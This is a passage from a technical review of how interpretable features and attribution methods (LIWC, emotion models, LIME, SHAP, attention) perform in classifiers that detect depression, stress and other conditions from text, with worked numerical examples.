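The reason for the small gain from LIWC is still unknown. Yeh and colleagues tried to predict the LIWC scores from the other inputs and on average could not, which suggests that those inputs do not already contain everything LIWC measures. The results come from classifiers that represent each person as one fixed list of numbers and use speech and text models that the researchers did not adjust to the task. A system that follows a conversation turn by turn, or is trained end to end, could behave differently. The comparisons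 in the table also always added LIWC to other inputs, whereas Chen and colleagues used it alone.

Even the descriptive findings varied. One of the Chinese collections had a median of only 68 tokens per person, and 43% of LIWC's categories were zero for the average participant. In that collection, depressed people did not refer to themselves more than others, although heavy use of "I" is among the best-known markers of depression. Yeh and colleagues conclude that LIWC is useful for describing how people speak in a particular setting, but that a gain in accuracy does not by itself prove that the named categories caused it.

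If a classifier is a weighted sum, a chart showing that sadness words raised a patient's score accurately describes the calculation. But the chart doesn't show a psychiatrist whether the sadness score made the classifier more accurate. In Yeh and colleagues' classifiers, the whole LIWC block added almost nothing to accuracy.

### Emotion without emotion words

Patients often describe what happened without naming a feeling. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short scenes, each meant to evoke one of eight emotions without naming it. In a scene meant to evoke rage, a man finds that his daughter's college fund has been emptied by his brother in six withdrawals over nine months. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. Each scene has a neutral version with the same people and objects. In this scene's neutral version, the fund has grown by 4% and the man updates a spreadsheet.

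The NRC lexicon matched fewer emotion words in the emotional scenes than in the neutral ones (6.0% against 7.1%). VADER, which scores words as positive or negative, separated the two groups, but only through words such as "died" and "wrong". It scored scenes of amazement as strongly negative and scenes of grief as slightly positive.

Keeman then tried a small language model trained to recognise emotions on GoEmotions. It gave the emotional scenes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.24 for the neutral ones, so it detected some emotion in them. But it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of the scenes (about 10 of 192), below the 14.3% expected from guessing among its seven labels. For most of the target emotions, it tended to predict disgust. On 90 texts that did contain emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time.

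Seven labels cannot match eight emotions exactly, which may lower accuracy somewhat. This mismatch can't explain the gap, though, because the texts with emotion words covered the same eight emotions. The scenes are also in the third person and come from a single clinical psychologist, who intended them for research on how language models represent emotion, not for testing clinical tools. Patients' writing about themselves may be easier or harder to classify.

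The weakness seems to come from this kind of emotion model rather than from language models in general. In Keeman's earlier work with 96 similar scenes, classifiers trained on the internal activity of six larger language models told emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly. They were only 1% to 7% less accurate at naming the emotion in these scenes than in texts with emotion words. A developer could take emotion features from a larger model like these, but would have to check them on patients' own writing.

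A patient who writes "I've stopped opening the curtains and my neighbour has the dog now" uses no emotion words. The small model might well raise the total emotion score, which would be useful, but label the emotion as disgust, which would mislead the psychiatrist. For such texts, displaying only "emotional content, type unclear" would be more accurate than naming an emotion.

### What a readable name guarantees

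How much a reader can infer from a feature named "sadness" depends on where the feature came from. A word-list feature shows that certain words appeared, and anyone with the list can reproduce the count. A feature from a trained emotion model shows that the text resembles others labeled "sadness", and those labels may have come from raters who disagreed or from another model. If the feature is a learned sub-emotion, the name describes where the cluster started, and training may have moved it since.

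None of these meanings establishes that the patient is sad, and a feature that does measure sadness may still have no effect on the prediction. The developer has to check separately what the feature measures and whether it affects the prediction.

To check the measurement, clinicians can read a sample of the counted words in their sentences and decide whether the emotion is present and belongs to the patient. If 50 of 100 sampled words were counted wrongly, the true error rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to reject the feature. Finding missed emotions requires a second sample, from texts in which clinicians have marked the emotions themselves. The display should also show the counted words in their sentences. A psychiatrist who sees "sadness: 8.3%" next to "I'm not sad" and "My sister was diagnosed with depression" will dismiss the score within seconds. Being able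 to check a score this way is the main practical advantage of a word list over a neural network.

To check whether the emotion features contribute to the predictions, the developer can retrain the classifier with each patient's emotion scores swapped for another patient's, as Yeh and colleagues did, and test it on new patients. If accuracy stays the same, the emotion features may still help to describe a text, but the display shouldn't present them as reasons for the prediction. This test needs far more patients than the hand check, because a few dozen people are too few to detect a difference of 0.01 in macro-F1.

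## Measuring how much accuracy interpretable features cost

Yeh and colleagues added LIWC scores to classifiers that already had modern speech and text inputs, and accuracy hardly changed. An interpretable model must predict from readable features alone, without those opaque inputs, so many researchers expect it to be less accurate. In *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) state that rules, decision trees and regression are perfectly transparent but lack predictive power on complex data. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't give a clinic choosing between two classifiers an estimate of how much accuracy it would lose.

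### How to run a fair comparison

Published accuracy figures rarely show how much accuracy a classifier loses by using interpretable features. The review *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* reports about 88% accuracy for neural networks that diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans and about 81% for decision trees that detect anxiety from wearable devices. The seven-point difference could come from the illness, the data or the people studied as easily as from the type of model. Measuring the loss requires training a classifier with interpretable features and one without them on the same texts, then testing both on the same test texts.

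The interpretable and black-box models also need equal development effort. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, questions whether it is fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018. Developers should tune both models by trying several settings on a validation set and keeping the best. They should also try several interpretable methods, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found no stable ranking among them for classification. They must not use the test set for any of these choices.

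Neural networks start from random weights, so the same model scores differently each time someone trains it. *Dreaddit* (Turcan and McKeown, 2019), a collection of 3,553 Reddit posts that crowd workers labelled as stressed or not, had a baseline F1 of about 80 out of 100. In *Emotion-Infused Models for Explainable Psychological Stress Detection*, Turcan, Muresan and McKeown (2021) trained the same kind of BERT model three times and got an average F1 of 78.9, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They concluded that the earlier score was at the high end of the random variation.

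The size of the test set also matters. Suppose the black box is right on 16% of patients for whom the interpretable model is wrong, and the reverse holds for 9%. The true accuracy gap is then seven points. The measured gap could easily fall between −3 and 17 points with 100 test patients, and between 4 and 10 points with 1,000.

Finally, a gap in F1 means little to a clinic, which has to deal with individual mistakes. Two formulas convert it:

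extra missed cases per 1,000 = 1,000 × base rate × (recall of black box − recall of interpretable model)

extra false alarms per 1,000 = 1,000 × (1 − base rate) × (specificity of black box − specificity of interpretable model)

### Five conditions on Reddit

The most detailed comparison for mental health text is *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior* (2023), which measured 498 features in each post. Of these, 192 describe sentence complexity, vocabulary, readability, cohesion (how sentences connect) and style, and the other 306 come from seven word lists, including LIWC and the NRC lexicon. The features were fed to a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one sentence at a time and carries forward a memory of earlier sentences. The study compared this network with a black box, MentalRoBERTa, which, like the closely related MentalBERT, was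 trained on Reddit posts about mental health.

The texts for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), anxiety, bipolar disorder and depression came from Reddit users who reported a professional diagnosis, and from matched controls. The collection excludes posts in mental health forums and posts that mention mental health terms. The Aachen and Amsterdam researchers kept one post per person, averaging about 100 words, and balanced the classes. The depression task had 7,818 posts from diagnosed users and 7,816 from controls. They used Dreaddit for stress.

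| Condition | Best of three feature sets (F1) | All 498 features (F1) | MentalRoBERTa (F1) | Gap with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 64.81 | 62.52 | 70.50 | 5.69 |
| ADHD | 58.57 | 58.45 | 64.72 | 6.15 |
| Depression | 62.89 | 62.89 | 70.08 | 7.19 |
| Bipolar disorder | 64.19 | 61.72 | 71.83 | 7.64 |
| Stress | 70.78 | 70.78 | 81.62 | 10.84 |

The researchers give the average gap as 7.51 points. This slightly favours the features, because they used the best-scoring set for each condition, whether general features, word lists or both. With all 498 features used for every condition, the average gap is about 8.5 points. The paper gives one score per model and doesn't show how much scores vary over repeated runs, so the order of the four conditions with similar gaps could be due to chance.

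The labels probably explain the larger gap for stress. Dreaddit's annotators judged each post by reading it, and nobody removed the words that gave the answer away. Turcan and McKeown had called stress detection "a highly lexical problem". A model given the words has an advantage over one given only counts and averages, and the Aachen and Amsterdam researchers offer much the same explanation. Some of a black box's extra accuracy on such data may therefore come from keywords that a psychiatrist would not accept as evidence.

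At a base rate of 10%, the depression gap would mean about 70 extra errors per 1,000 people. This estimate assumes that each model's recall is the same for people with and without depression, because the paper gives only the average of the two.

| Classifier | Depressed people missed | Others wrongly flagged | All errors | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 498 features | 37 of 100 | 334 of 900 | 371 | 16% |
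| MentalRoBERTa | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 300 | 21% |
| Always "not depressed" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 | – |

Nearly all the extra errors are false alarms. But a clinic could use neither model, because a single short post about something other than mental health contains little evidence of depression. On such posts, readable features lost about a third of MentalRoBERTa's accuracy gain over the 50% that guessing would score. We can't infer from this how much they would lose on an interview transcript.

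### A recurrent network on readable features

Readable features do not make the recurrent network interpretable. In Joyce and colleagues' terms, the researchers made the features f readable but left the computation g opaque. Each of the network's three layers has 512 units per direction, for a total of roughly 17 million weights. The invented four-sentence message would enter it as 498 numbers per sentence, 1,992 in all, and nobody could trace a score of 0.80 back through the weights to those numbers.

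The researchers could not interpret the network directly either, so they used a version of LIME, a post hoc explanation method they also applied to MentalRoBERTa, to find out which features mattered. For depression, cohesion ranked first among the general features and readability last. LIWC ranked last among the word lists. Knowing that "cohesion" had raised a patient's score would not tell a psychiatrist what to ask the patient about.

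The study therefore measured how much accuracy a neural network loses when it is restricted to readable inputs. A fully interpretable model might lose more, since it would also need a simpler final step, such as logistic regression, and far fewer features. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two.

A developer can measure the accuracy lost by using readable features separately from the accuracy lost by using a simple model. To do this, the developer trains logistic regression and a neural network on the same texts, each once with readable features and once with opaque numerical features from a language model. If the readable features score equally well with both methods, the neural network doesn't improve accuracy and the developer can drop it.

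### Training on emotion labels as well

The 2023 study also tried to make the black box itself easier to explain. It borrowed a method from Turcan and colleagues, who trained BERT to detect stress and emotion together. Such a model has shared layers that process the text and a separate output for each task. Training reduces a combined loss, where a loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse:

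total loss = λ × stress loss + (1 − λ) × emotion loss

The developers tune λ, a number between 0 and 1 that weights the stress loss, while 1 − λ weights the emotion loss. Suppose the model gives the correct stress label a probability of 0.6 and the correct emotion label 0.4. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which gives 0.51 for stress and 0.92 for emotion. With λ = 0.8, the total is 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.59. Both terms influence the shared layers, so the model should learn to represent emotion even though its main task is detecting stress.

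The method needs posts with both kinds of label, and no such collection existed. Turcan and colleagues trained a separate model on GoEmotions and used its predictions as the emotion labels for Dreaddit. Because wrong labels would add noise, they used only the simplified sets of emotions that this model predicted best. On the six basic emotions plus neutral, its macro-F1 was only 0.62. The 2023 study nevertheless used the six basic emotions for its own machine-made labels. It also added a second extra task, predicting the self-reported personality types of members of another forum.

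Turcan and colleagues tried two other designs. One alternated between training on stress posts and emotion posts, so that each kept its human labels. The other trained on emotion first and then on stress.

| Model for detecting stress | F1, average and spread over three runs |
|---|---|
| BERT alone | 78.9 ± 1.1 |
| Shared loss with machine-made labels, best version | 79.0 ± 0.2 |
| Alternating tasks, best version | 80.3 ± 1.4 |
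| Emotion first, then stress, best version | 80.3 ± 0.2 |

None of the models differed significantly from BERT. *Improving Minority Stress Detection with Emotions* (2023), which reused all three designs, also reports that they had not significantly improved general stress detection.

The 2023 study reports an average accuracy gain of 1.39% over MentalRoBERTa across the five conditions. The gain was 0.08% for depression, and there was a small loss for stress. These figures again use the best of three versions (emotion, personality or both) for each condition. The emotion version alone gained about 0.45 points on average, mostly from ADHD, where accuracy rose by 3.74 points. For depression, its accuracy fell by 1.16 points.

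Choosing the best of three models can produce a gain of this size by luck. If three equally good models vary from run to run as much as Turcan and colleagues' BERT did, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points in accuracy, the best of them can be expected to beat their average by about 1.1 points. The 2023 test sets may have been large enough to reduce that variation, but only repeated runs could show whether they were. Emotion training seems to do little harm to accuracy but doesn't clearly improve it, so its value depends on whether it improves the explanations.

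### Whether emotion explained the predictions

In the 2023 study, training on emotions did not increase the models' measured reliance on emotion words. The study used a score based on the model's internal attention weights to pick out the ten most influential words in each post. On average over the five conditions, the figure for LIWC's emotion words fell from 4.7% with MentalRoBERTa to 4.4% with the emotion-trained models. For depression it fell from 5.0% to 4.3%. Turcan and colleagues had found the same pattern with the shared loss, where 16% of the available emotion words ranked among the most influential, compared with 19% for plain BERT. The figure rose to 22% in their model that alternated between tasks and used the six basic emotions. Emotion can influence the shared layers other than through single emotion words, so the drop doesn't prove that the training failed, but a rise would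 have been the simplest evidence that it worked.

The study also reports how strongly each condition's labels correlated with the machine-made emotion labels. The correlation between stress and joy was −0.97. At that strength, a rule that called a post stressed whenever it lacked the joy label would be right about 98% of the time, while MentalRoBERTa, which the researchers trained specifically to detect stress, was right 82% of the time. About half the posts would also have to carry the joy label, even though Turcan and McKeown chose the forums because people there discuss stressful things. Depression had an equally unlikely correlation of −0.93 with the "thinking" personality type. These results more likely come from an error, or from emotion labels that somehow contained information about the stress labels, than from a real psychological relationship. The paper's text and table also disagree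 on the correlation between ADHD and disgust, which is 0.38 in the text and −0.13 in the table.

Even plausible correlations would show only that two sets of labels go together. Turcan and colleagues suggest that a clinician could use the predicted emotions, such as a strong pattern of fear and anger, to understand more fully why a classifier detected stress. But the classifier predicts emotions alongside stress, and its stress prediction need not depend on them.

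In one of the paper's own examples, the models' stress prediction conflicts with the emotions meant to explain it. The post describes a manager who haggled over the writer's salary and a coworker who reported the writer's antidepressants to the boss, "who smiled". The annotators had labelled the post "not stress". The emotion-trained models called it stressed, relying on "aggressive" (from "passive aggressive") and on swearing, while their emotion outputs wrongly labelled it joyful or positive because of words such as "smiled". A clinician would see "stressed" with "joy" as the explanation. Emotion training did help on another post, about a friend who keeps going back to a partner. Plain BERT missed the writer's stress, but the emotion-trained models detected it from the word "crying".

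A readable component can go unused even when designers build it into the model's path to a prediction. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) tested a suicide risk model with a layer of readable concepts just before its output. The model scored 0.7358 with the concepts and 0.7403 after the researchers set them all to zero. The final step was also connected directly to the underlying text model, which supplied everything the prediction needed. Setting the readable part to zero is a quick test, and a developer who offers such a model to a clinic should be able to report the result.

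### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is about data with naturally meaningful features, such as age or number of past crimes, on which she argues that logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks. In one of her examples, a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts use.

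She also objects to testing models on a fixed dataset. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data. Understanding the models let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting those improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. Similarly, Fong and colleagues found that sorting interviews by symptom raised accuracy in their work on psychosis risk.

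Other evidence is mixed. A study cited in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) compared models on 16 drug-research tasks and found that the interpretable ones lost only a little accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model, and its discussion tends to disagree with Rudin. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) agrees with her on the general question but accepts that very small models almost always lose accuracy.

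The gaps in the 2023 study don't refute Rudin, whose argument is strongest for data that already has meaningful features. With free text, someone has to construct the features, and the classifier can't use whatever they leave out. *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media* (2025) suggests that most of the loss happens at this stage. Recurrent networks given contextual embeddings from BERT, which represent each word according to the sentence around it, were 89% to 98% accurate, against 92% to 99% for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. The same kind of network performed very badly with embeddings that ignore context. Accuracies that high on Reddit posts suggest an easy task, but the comparison still implies that the 2023 features lowered accuracy more than the recurrent network did.

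That study also built its features once and never changed them. Rudin would have examined the errors and revised the features, which is slow work with 498 of them.

### Features from language models

A language model can now do that revision, as Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, show. The method has five steps:

1. The language model sees labelled examples and proposes ten yes-or-no questions about a text.
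2. It answers all ten for every training text.
3. A logistic regression learns a weight for each answer.
4. The program reports which texts the regression got wrong and how much accuracy drops without each question.
5. The language model keeps the useful questions and replaces the others. The program accepts the new list only if it scores better in cross-validation, then repeats the cycle.

In one test, the method replaced "Presence of exclamation marks" with a question about concrete threats, which separated anger from other emotions. For depression, a question might be "Does the writer report sleeping badly for at least two weeks?" The answer for the invented message would be yes, regardless of the sister's diagnosis.

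Butler and colleagues compared the method with asking the same language model for the label directly. They used 500 texts per task, 100 of them for testing. None of the tasks was about mental health, though one was sorting GoEmotions comments into seven classes.

| Task | Word counts | Ten questions, first list | Ten questions, revised | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
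| Emotion of a comment | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

On emotions, the revised questions classified about two more comments in 100 correctly than the language model did, a difference well within chance. On credit risk, the language model called most applicants risky whatever their records contained, and the readable features did much better. On news, where the topic names are self-explanatory, using the questions lowered accuracy by about eight points. The final step is fully interpretable, but the answers still come from an opaque model, and a wrong answer directly affects the sum. A clinician can at least check each answer against the text.

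In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to read mental health posts and describe each writer's mental state in a sentence or two, then trained simple classifiers on the descriptions. For telling depressed from other posts, logistic regression on the descriptions was about 89% accurate, while GPT-5.5 answering directly was about 97% or 98% accurate. For classifying severity into four levels, logistic regression on the descriptions was the most accurate method, at 58%, and clearly beat GPT-5.5's direct answers.

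The first result probably overstates GPT-5.5's performance. All the non-depressed posts came from two forums, one where people ask whether they behaved badly and one where they confess mistakes, so recognising the kind of story was enough to identify them. The classifiers are also less interpretable than they appear. A psychiatrist can read the description, but the logistic regression receives it as 768 unnamed numbers, and its weights cannot show which phrase raised the score.

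Results from clinical conversations are closer to what a psychiatrist needs. In *Reading between the Lines* (2026), language models rated depression severity well from clinical interviews without any training, while staging dementia needed explicit features and a regression. Structured symptom ratings improved the predictions further. In AIDA, a method described in *EmoTrack* (2026), a language model scores 23 clinical, linguistic and cognitive features, which are then used in a regression. Because each session becomes a single list of scores, the regression can't show which of the patient's remarks mattered. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, read a depression signal directly from a language model's internal activity and reached an AUC of 0.789.

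The highest AUC in this section comes from a black-box model. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, who work for the company Slingshot AI, predicted PHQ-9 scores from people's conversations with a mental health chatbot. Their model reached an AUC of 0.88 for identifying scores of 10 or more in 422 new users. This result can't be compared directly with Zhu and colleagues' 0.789 because the two studies used different texts and labels.

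The one direct comparison from ordinary clinics, by Chen and colleagues, found only a small gap between a regression on LIWC counts and a large language model. But they trained the regression on clinic visits, whereas they just instructed the language model to act as an experienced psychiatrist and output a probability for each visit. A fairer test would add a regression on the language model's answers to specific questions, and compare all three models on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed by interview.

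## Tracing a prediction back to the words of the text

A clinic that chooses a black-box classifier for its accuracy can still ask which words produced a particular score. Feature attribution methods give each word or sentence a number that estimates its contribution to the score. Of the depression detection studies in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, 70% relied mainly on a method called SHAP, 15% used one called LIME, 5% combined the two and 10% used neither. Both methods rerun the classifier on altered copies of the text. Other researchers display attention weights, which many neural networks already compute when making a prediction.

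Suppose the 0.80 for the invented message came from a neural network instead of the earlier table of weights. A developer reruns the network, always keeping the sentences about sleep and emptiness and either including or removing the other two.

| Text given to the network | Score |
|---|---|
| Sleep and emptiness only | 0.10 |
| Sleep, emptiness and guilt | 0.35 |
| Sleep, emptiness and the sister's diagnosis | 0.60 |
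| All four sentences | 0.80 |

### Attention weights

BERT and similar networks, known as transformers, represent each token as a list of numbers and update the lists layer by layer. To update one token, a part of the network called an attention head scores how relevant every token in the text is to it. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

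The head multiplies each token's value (another list of numbers) by that token's weight, then adds the results to get the updated list. Suppose the head is updating the token from which the network predicts the label, and the only other tokens are "guilty", "sister" and "depression", with scores of 1, 0 and 2. Their weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so a heatmap would colour "depression" darkest.

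However, the model multiplies each weight by the word's value. If the value of "depression" were zero, the word would contribute nothing despite receiving two thirds of the attention. Weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. The standard BERT also has 144 sets of weights, from 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the first layer, the list of numbers for "depression" contains information from "sister" and the other words around it.

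Researchers have still offered attention as an explanation. Zogan, Razzak and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Depression Detection with Multi-Modalities Using a Hybrid Deep Learning Model*, weighted each word within a tweet and each tweet within a user's history, and presented the weights as the reasons for the prediction. *AttentionDep* (2025) weights single words and pairs of words to explain how severe a writer's depression is. It notes that researchers disagree about whether attention measures importance, but justifies using it because the effect of a word's features on the output is proportional to the word's attention weight. This is true, but the effect also depends on the other factors that the weight is multiplied by. In posts labelled severe, the model gave high weights to phrases such as "diagnosed anxiety", which could equally describe the writer's sister.

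### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the network. *Classification and analysis of text transcription from Thai depression assessment tasks* used it on a transformer that screens transcripts for depression. It works in five steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the score.
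3. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original, using e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ is a width that the developer chooses.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum that reproduces the network's scores, with errors on the most similar copies costing the most and a penalty for using many words.
5. Report the weight of each word in that sum.

When the units are whole sentences, the table above lists every possible copy of the invented message. A σ of 0.25 gives the full message a weight of 1, each copy missing one sentence about 0.75, and the shortest copy about 0.25. The best-fitting sum then assigns 0.465 to the sister's diagnosis and 0.215 to guilt. A much smaller σ would make the shortest copy almost irrelevant to the fit and move the two numbers toward 0.45 and 0.20.

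A 24-word message has about 16.8 million possible copies with different words removed, and LIME samples only a few thousand of them. A second run draws different copies and can give the words different weights.

### Shapley values

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. As *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains, each feature is a player and the payoff is the model's output. The Shapley value of feature i is:

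φᵢ = sum over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

N is the set of all features, S is any subset of N that excludes i, and f(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The last bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

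With two sentences, S is either empty or contains the other sentence, and the fraction is ½ both times:

guilt = ½ × (0.35 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.225

sister's diagnosis = ½ × (0.60 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.35) = 0.475

The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the lowest score and the full score. SHAP guarantees this and LIME does not, which is one reason the review of depression studies gives for SHAP's popularity. The number of word groups doubles with every extra word, so developers use approximations for text. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted regression to a sample of the groups, which makes it similar to LIME.

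The sister's diagnosis accounts for about two thirds of the 0.70. Without the sentence that mentions it, the score drops to 0.35, and a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would no longer flag the patient. The label may still be right, but a psychiatrist would reject its basis. A patient who wrote the first three sentences but had no diagnosed sister would also score 0.35, and the classifier would mistakenly leave them unflagged.

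### Words that classifiers for mental health text have used

Attribution has exposed faults in mental health classifiers. *MentalRoBERTa-Caps* applied LIME to a model that sorts posts by condition. Correct predictions often depended on terms such as "kill myself" and "episode", and wrong ones on words such as "Disneyland" and "name". An irrelevant word like "Disneyland" is easy to spot, but a list of isolated words wouldn't reveal that a model had misused a relevant one, such as "depression" in the sentence about the sister.

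According to Boulila and colleagues, a 2026 study in Scientific Reports by Irene Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues compared BERT with MentalBERT on Reddit posts from forums for anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder. MentalBERT performed slightly but consistently better, and LIME identified the language associated with each prediction. Because each post was labeled by the forum it came from, that language may include forum jargon, drug names and the names of the conditions as well as symptoms.

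In *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*, Islam, Haque and colleagues (2026) combined four transformers and used LIME on posts from DepressionEmo, whose labels include emptiness and worthlessness. LIME gave large weights to explicit phrases such as "feel empty". For figurative phrases such as "I'm tired of trying", the weights were smaller and deleting the highlighted words changed the score less. Figurative posts are where a psychiatrist would most want help seeing what the classifier had found.

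### What one number per word conceals

A Shapley value averages over every context, so it can hide how words interact. Guilt adds 0.25 to the score when the sister's diagnosis is absent and 0.20 when it is present, so the reported 0.225 never occurs. That difference is harmless, but averaging can mislead when a text contains negation. Suppose a network scores a text at 0.50 without the words "not" and "sad", 0.70 with "sad" alone, 0.50 with "not" alone and 0.40 with "not sad". The network handles the phrase correctly, since "not sad" lowers the score. Yet the Shapley values are +0.05 for "sad" and −0.15 for "not". The display would colour "sad" as evidence for depression, and a psychiatrist might conclude that the network had failed to account for the negation. Scoring "not sad" as a single unit would give the correct −0.10.

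Attribution methods can understate the importance of a symptom that a patient mentions more than once. Suppose a patient writes "I can't sleep" and, later, "my insomnia is back", and the classifier's score is 0.30 with neither statement and 0.60 with either one or both. Deleting one statement doesn't change the score, so a deletion method would give each an importance of zero. SHAP would give each 0.15. If the patient had mentioned insomnia only once, that statement would get 0.30, so each mention seems half as important when the symptom is repeated.

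Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing feature. Instead of deleting the sentence about the sister, the developer could change "depression" to "asthma". If the asthma version scored 0.20 without the guilt sentence and 0.50 with it, the Shapley value of the sister's depression would fall from 0.475 to 0.35 and that of guilt would rise from 0.225 to 0.25, even though the network and the message are unchanged. The deletion baseline measures the effect of the whole sentence, while the asthma baseline measures how much the word "depression" adds to a sentence about a sister's illness. A display of Shapley values should therefore state which baseline it uses.

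Finally, a reader can mistake SHAP values for causes of the illness. The review of depression studies illustrates SHAP with a patient whose high predicted risk comes from insomnia (20%), loss of pleasure (35%) and earlier treatment (18%). The 20% is insomnia's share of the model's calculation and doesn't measure how much insomnia contributed to the patient's depression.

### Testing an attribution by deletion

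If the highlighted words really drove a prediction, removing them should weaken it, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Two measures from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations, express these expectations as numbers:

comprehensiveness = score of the full text − score without the highlighted part

sufficiency = score of the full text − score with only the highlighted part

A faithful explanation has a high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. For the invented message, with the sentences about sleep and emptiness in place throughout, the results are:

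| Highlighted sentence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Sister's diagnosis | 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 |

The guilt sentence is a more plausible explanation than the sister's diagnosis but a less faithful one, and the test distinguishes them without any clinical judgement.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, ran similar tests on models that detect dementia from people's descriptions of a picture. One model, which predicts the missing word in the sentence "Patient has diagnosis ___", was slightly more accurate than an ordinary BERT classifier, at 82.9% against 80.8% on 48 transcripts. The researchers used Integrated Gradients, which moves the input step by step from a blank baseline to the real text and adds up each word's effect on the output along the way. They then hid the words that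 most supported a dementia prediction and put them back. With the top 20% restored, the ordinary BERT's probability of dementia rose by 0.081, as it should. For the more accurate model, it fell by 0.035. The words that supported that model's dementia predictions included "reach" and "cookies", which come from the picture that everyone described. The filler "uh" counted against dementia, although fillers can accompany cognitive impairment. So a clinic can't assume that a more accurate classifier also comes with a better explanation.

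The weakness of all these tests is that deletion produces unnatural text. A network trained on whole sentences may react to a gap because it has never seen such a sentence, even if the missing word didn't matter. Deleting "not" from the invented message leaves "I'm sad, just empty", which reverses the meaning instead of just removing information. The method of removal also affects the result. When Islam and colleagues removed LIME's top ten words, the score fell by 0.25 if they replaced each word with a blank marker, 0.28 if they deleted it, and 0.23 if they substituted a marker for unknown words.

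Boulila and colleagues' results suggest how large this distortion can be. When they masked condition names, which appeared in 45.4% of their test posts, macro-F1 fell from 0.844 to 0.753. On the posts that had never named a condition, it was 0.792, which they regard as the better estimate of performance without condition names. Some of the fall probably came from the masks themselves, though the two groups of posts may differ in other ways. A developer can avoid the problem on single messages by rewriting the sentence naturally, for example as "My sister visited last year", and rerunning the classifier.

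A deletion test also needs a comparison with removing random words, because removing ten words usually changes a score more than removing one. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* removed the top 1, 3, 5 and 10 words by SHAP value from depression posts. The drop in confidence correlated with the total SHAP value removed (r = 0.89). Both quantities tend to grow with the number of words removed, so some correlation would appear even with mediocre attributions. SHAP also has an advantage in a deletion test because it computes its values by removing words.

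Boulila and colleagues compared removing words chosen by attribution with removing random words. They used 98 posts that their three combined models classified correctly although one of the three was wrong. The combined answer stayed correct in 88% of the posts after they removed five random words, and in 86% after they removed five words to which all three models gave high importance. Posts often repeat their evidence, so other words may have made up for the missing ones. But when the researchers removed the five words that the two correct models weighted most differently from the wrong one, only 42% of the answers stayed correct. They had therefore used the attributions to find words that mattered, though they caution that these may simply have been the most informative words in each post.

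### Whether the methods agree on the same post

LIME's explanations of the same post can vary between runs. Islam and colleagues ran it five times on the same posts and compared the top ten words from each run. The average overlap, measured as the words in both lists divided by the words in either, was 0.66 for emotions and 0.68 for severity, or about eight words in common out of ten. For rare emotions such as suicidal intent, it was 0.61. SHAP looks steadier in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, which reports a correlation of 0.94 between the values of the top 20 words over ten runs. A few very influential words can produce a high correlation even if the rest of the list changes, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

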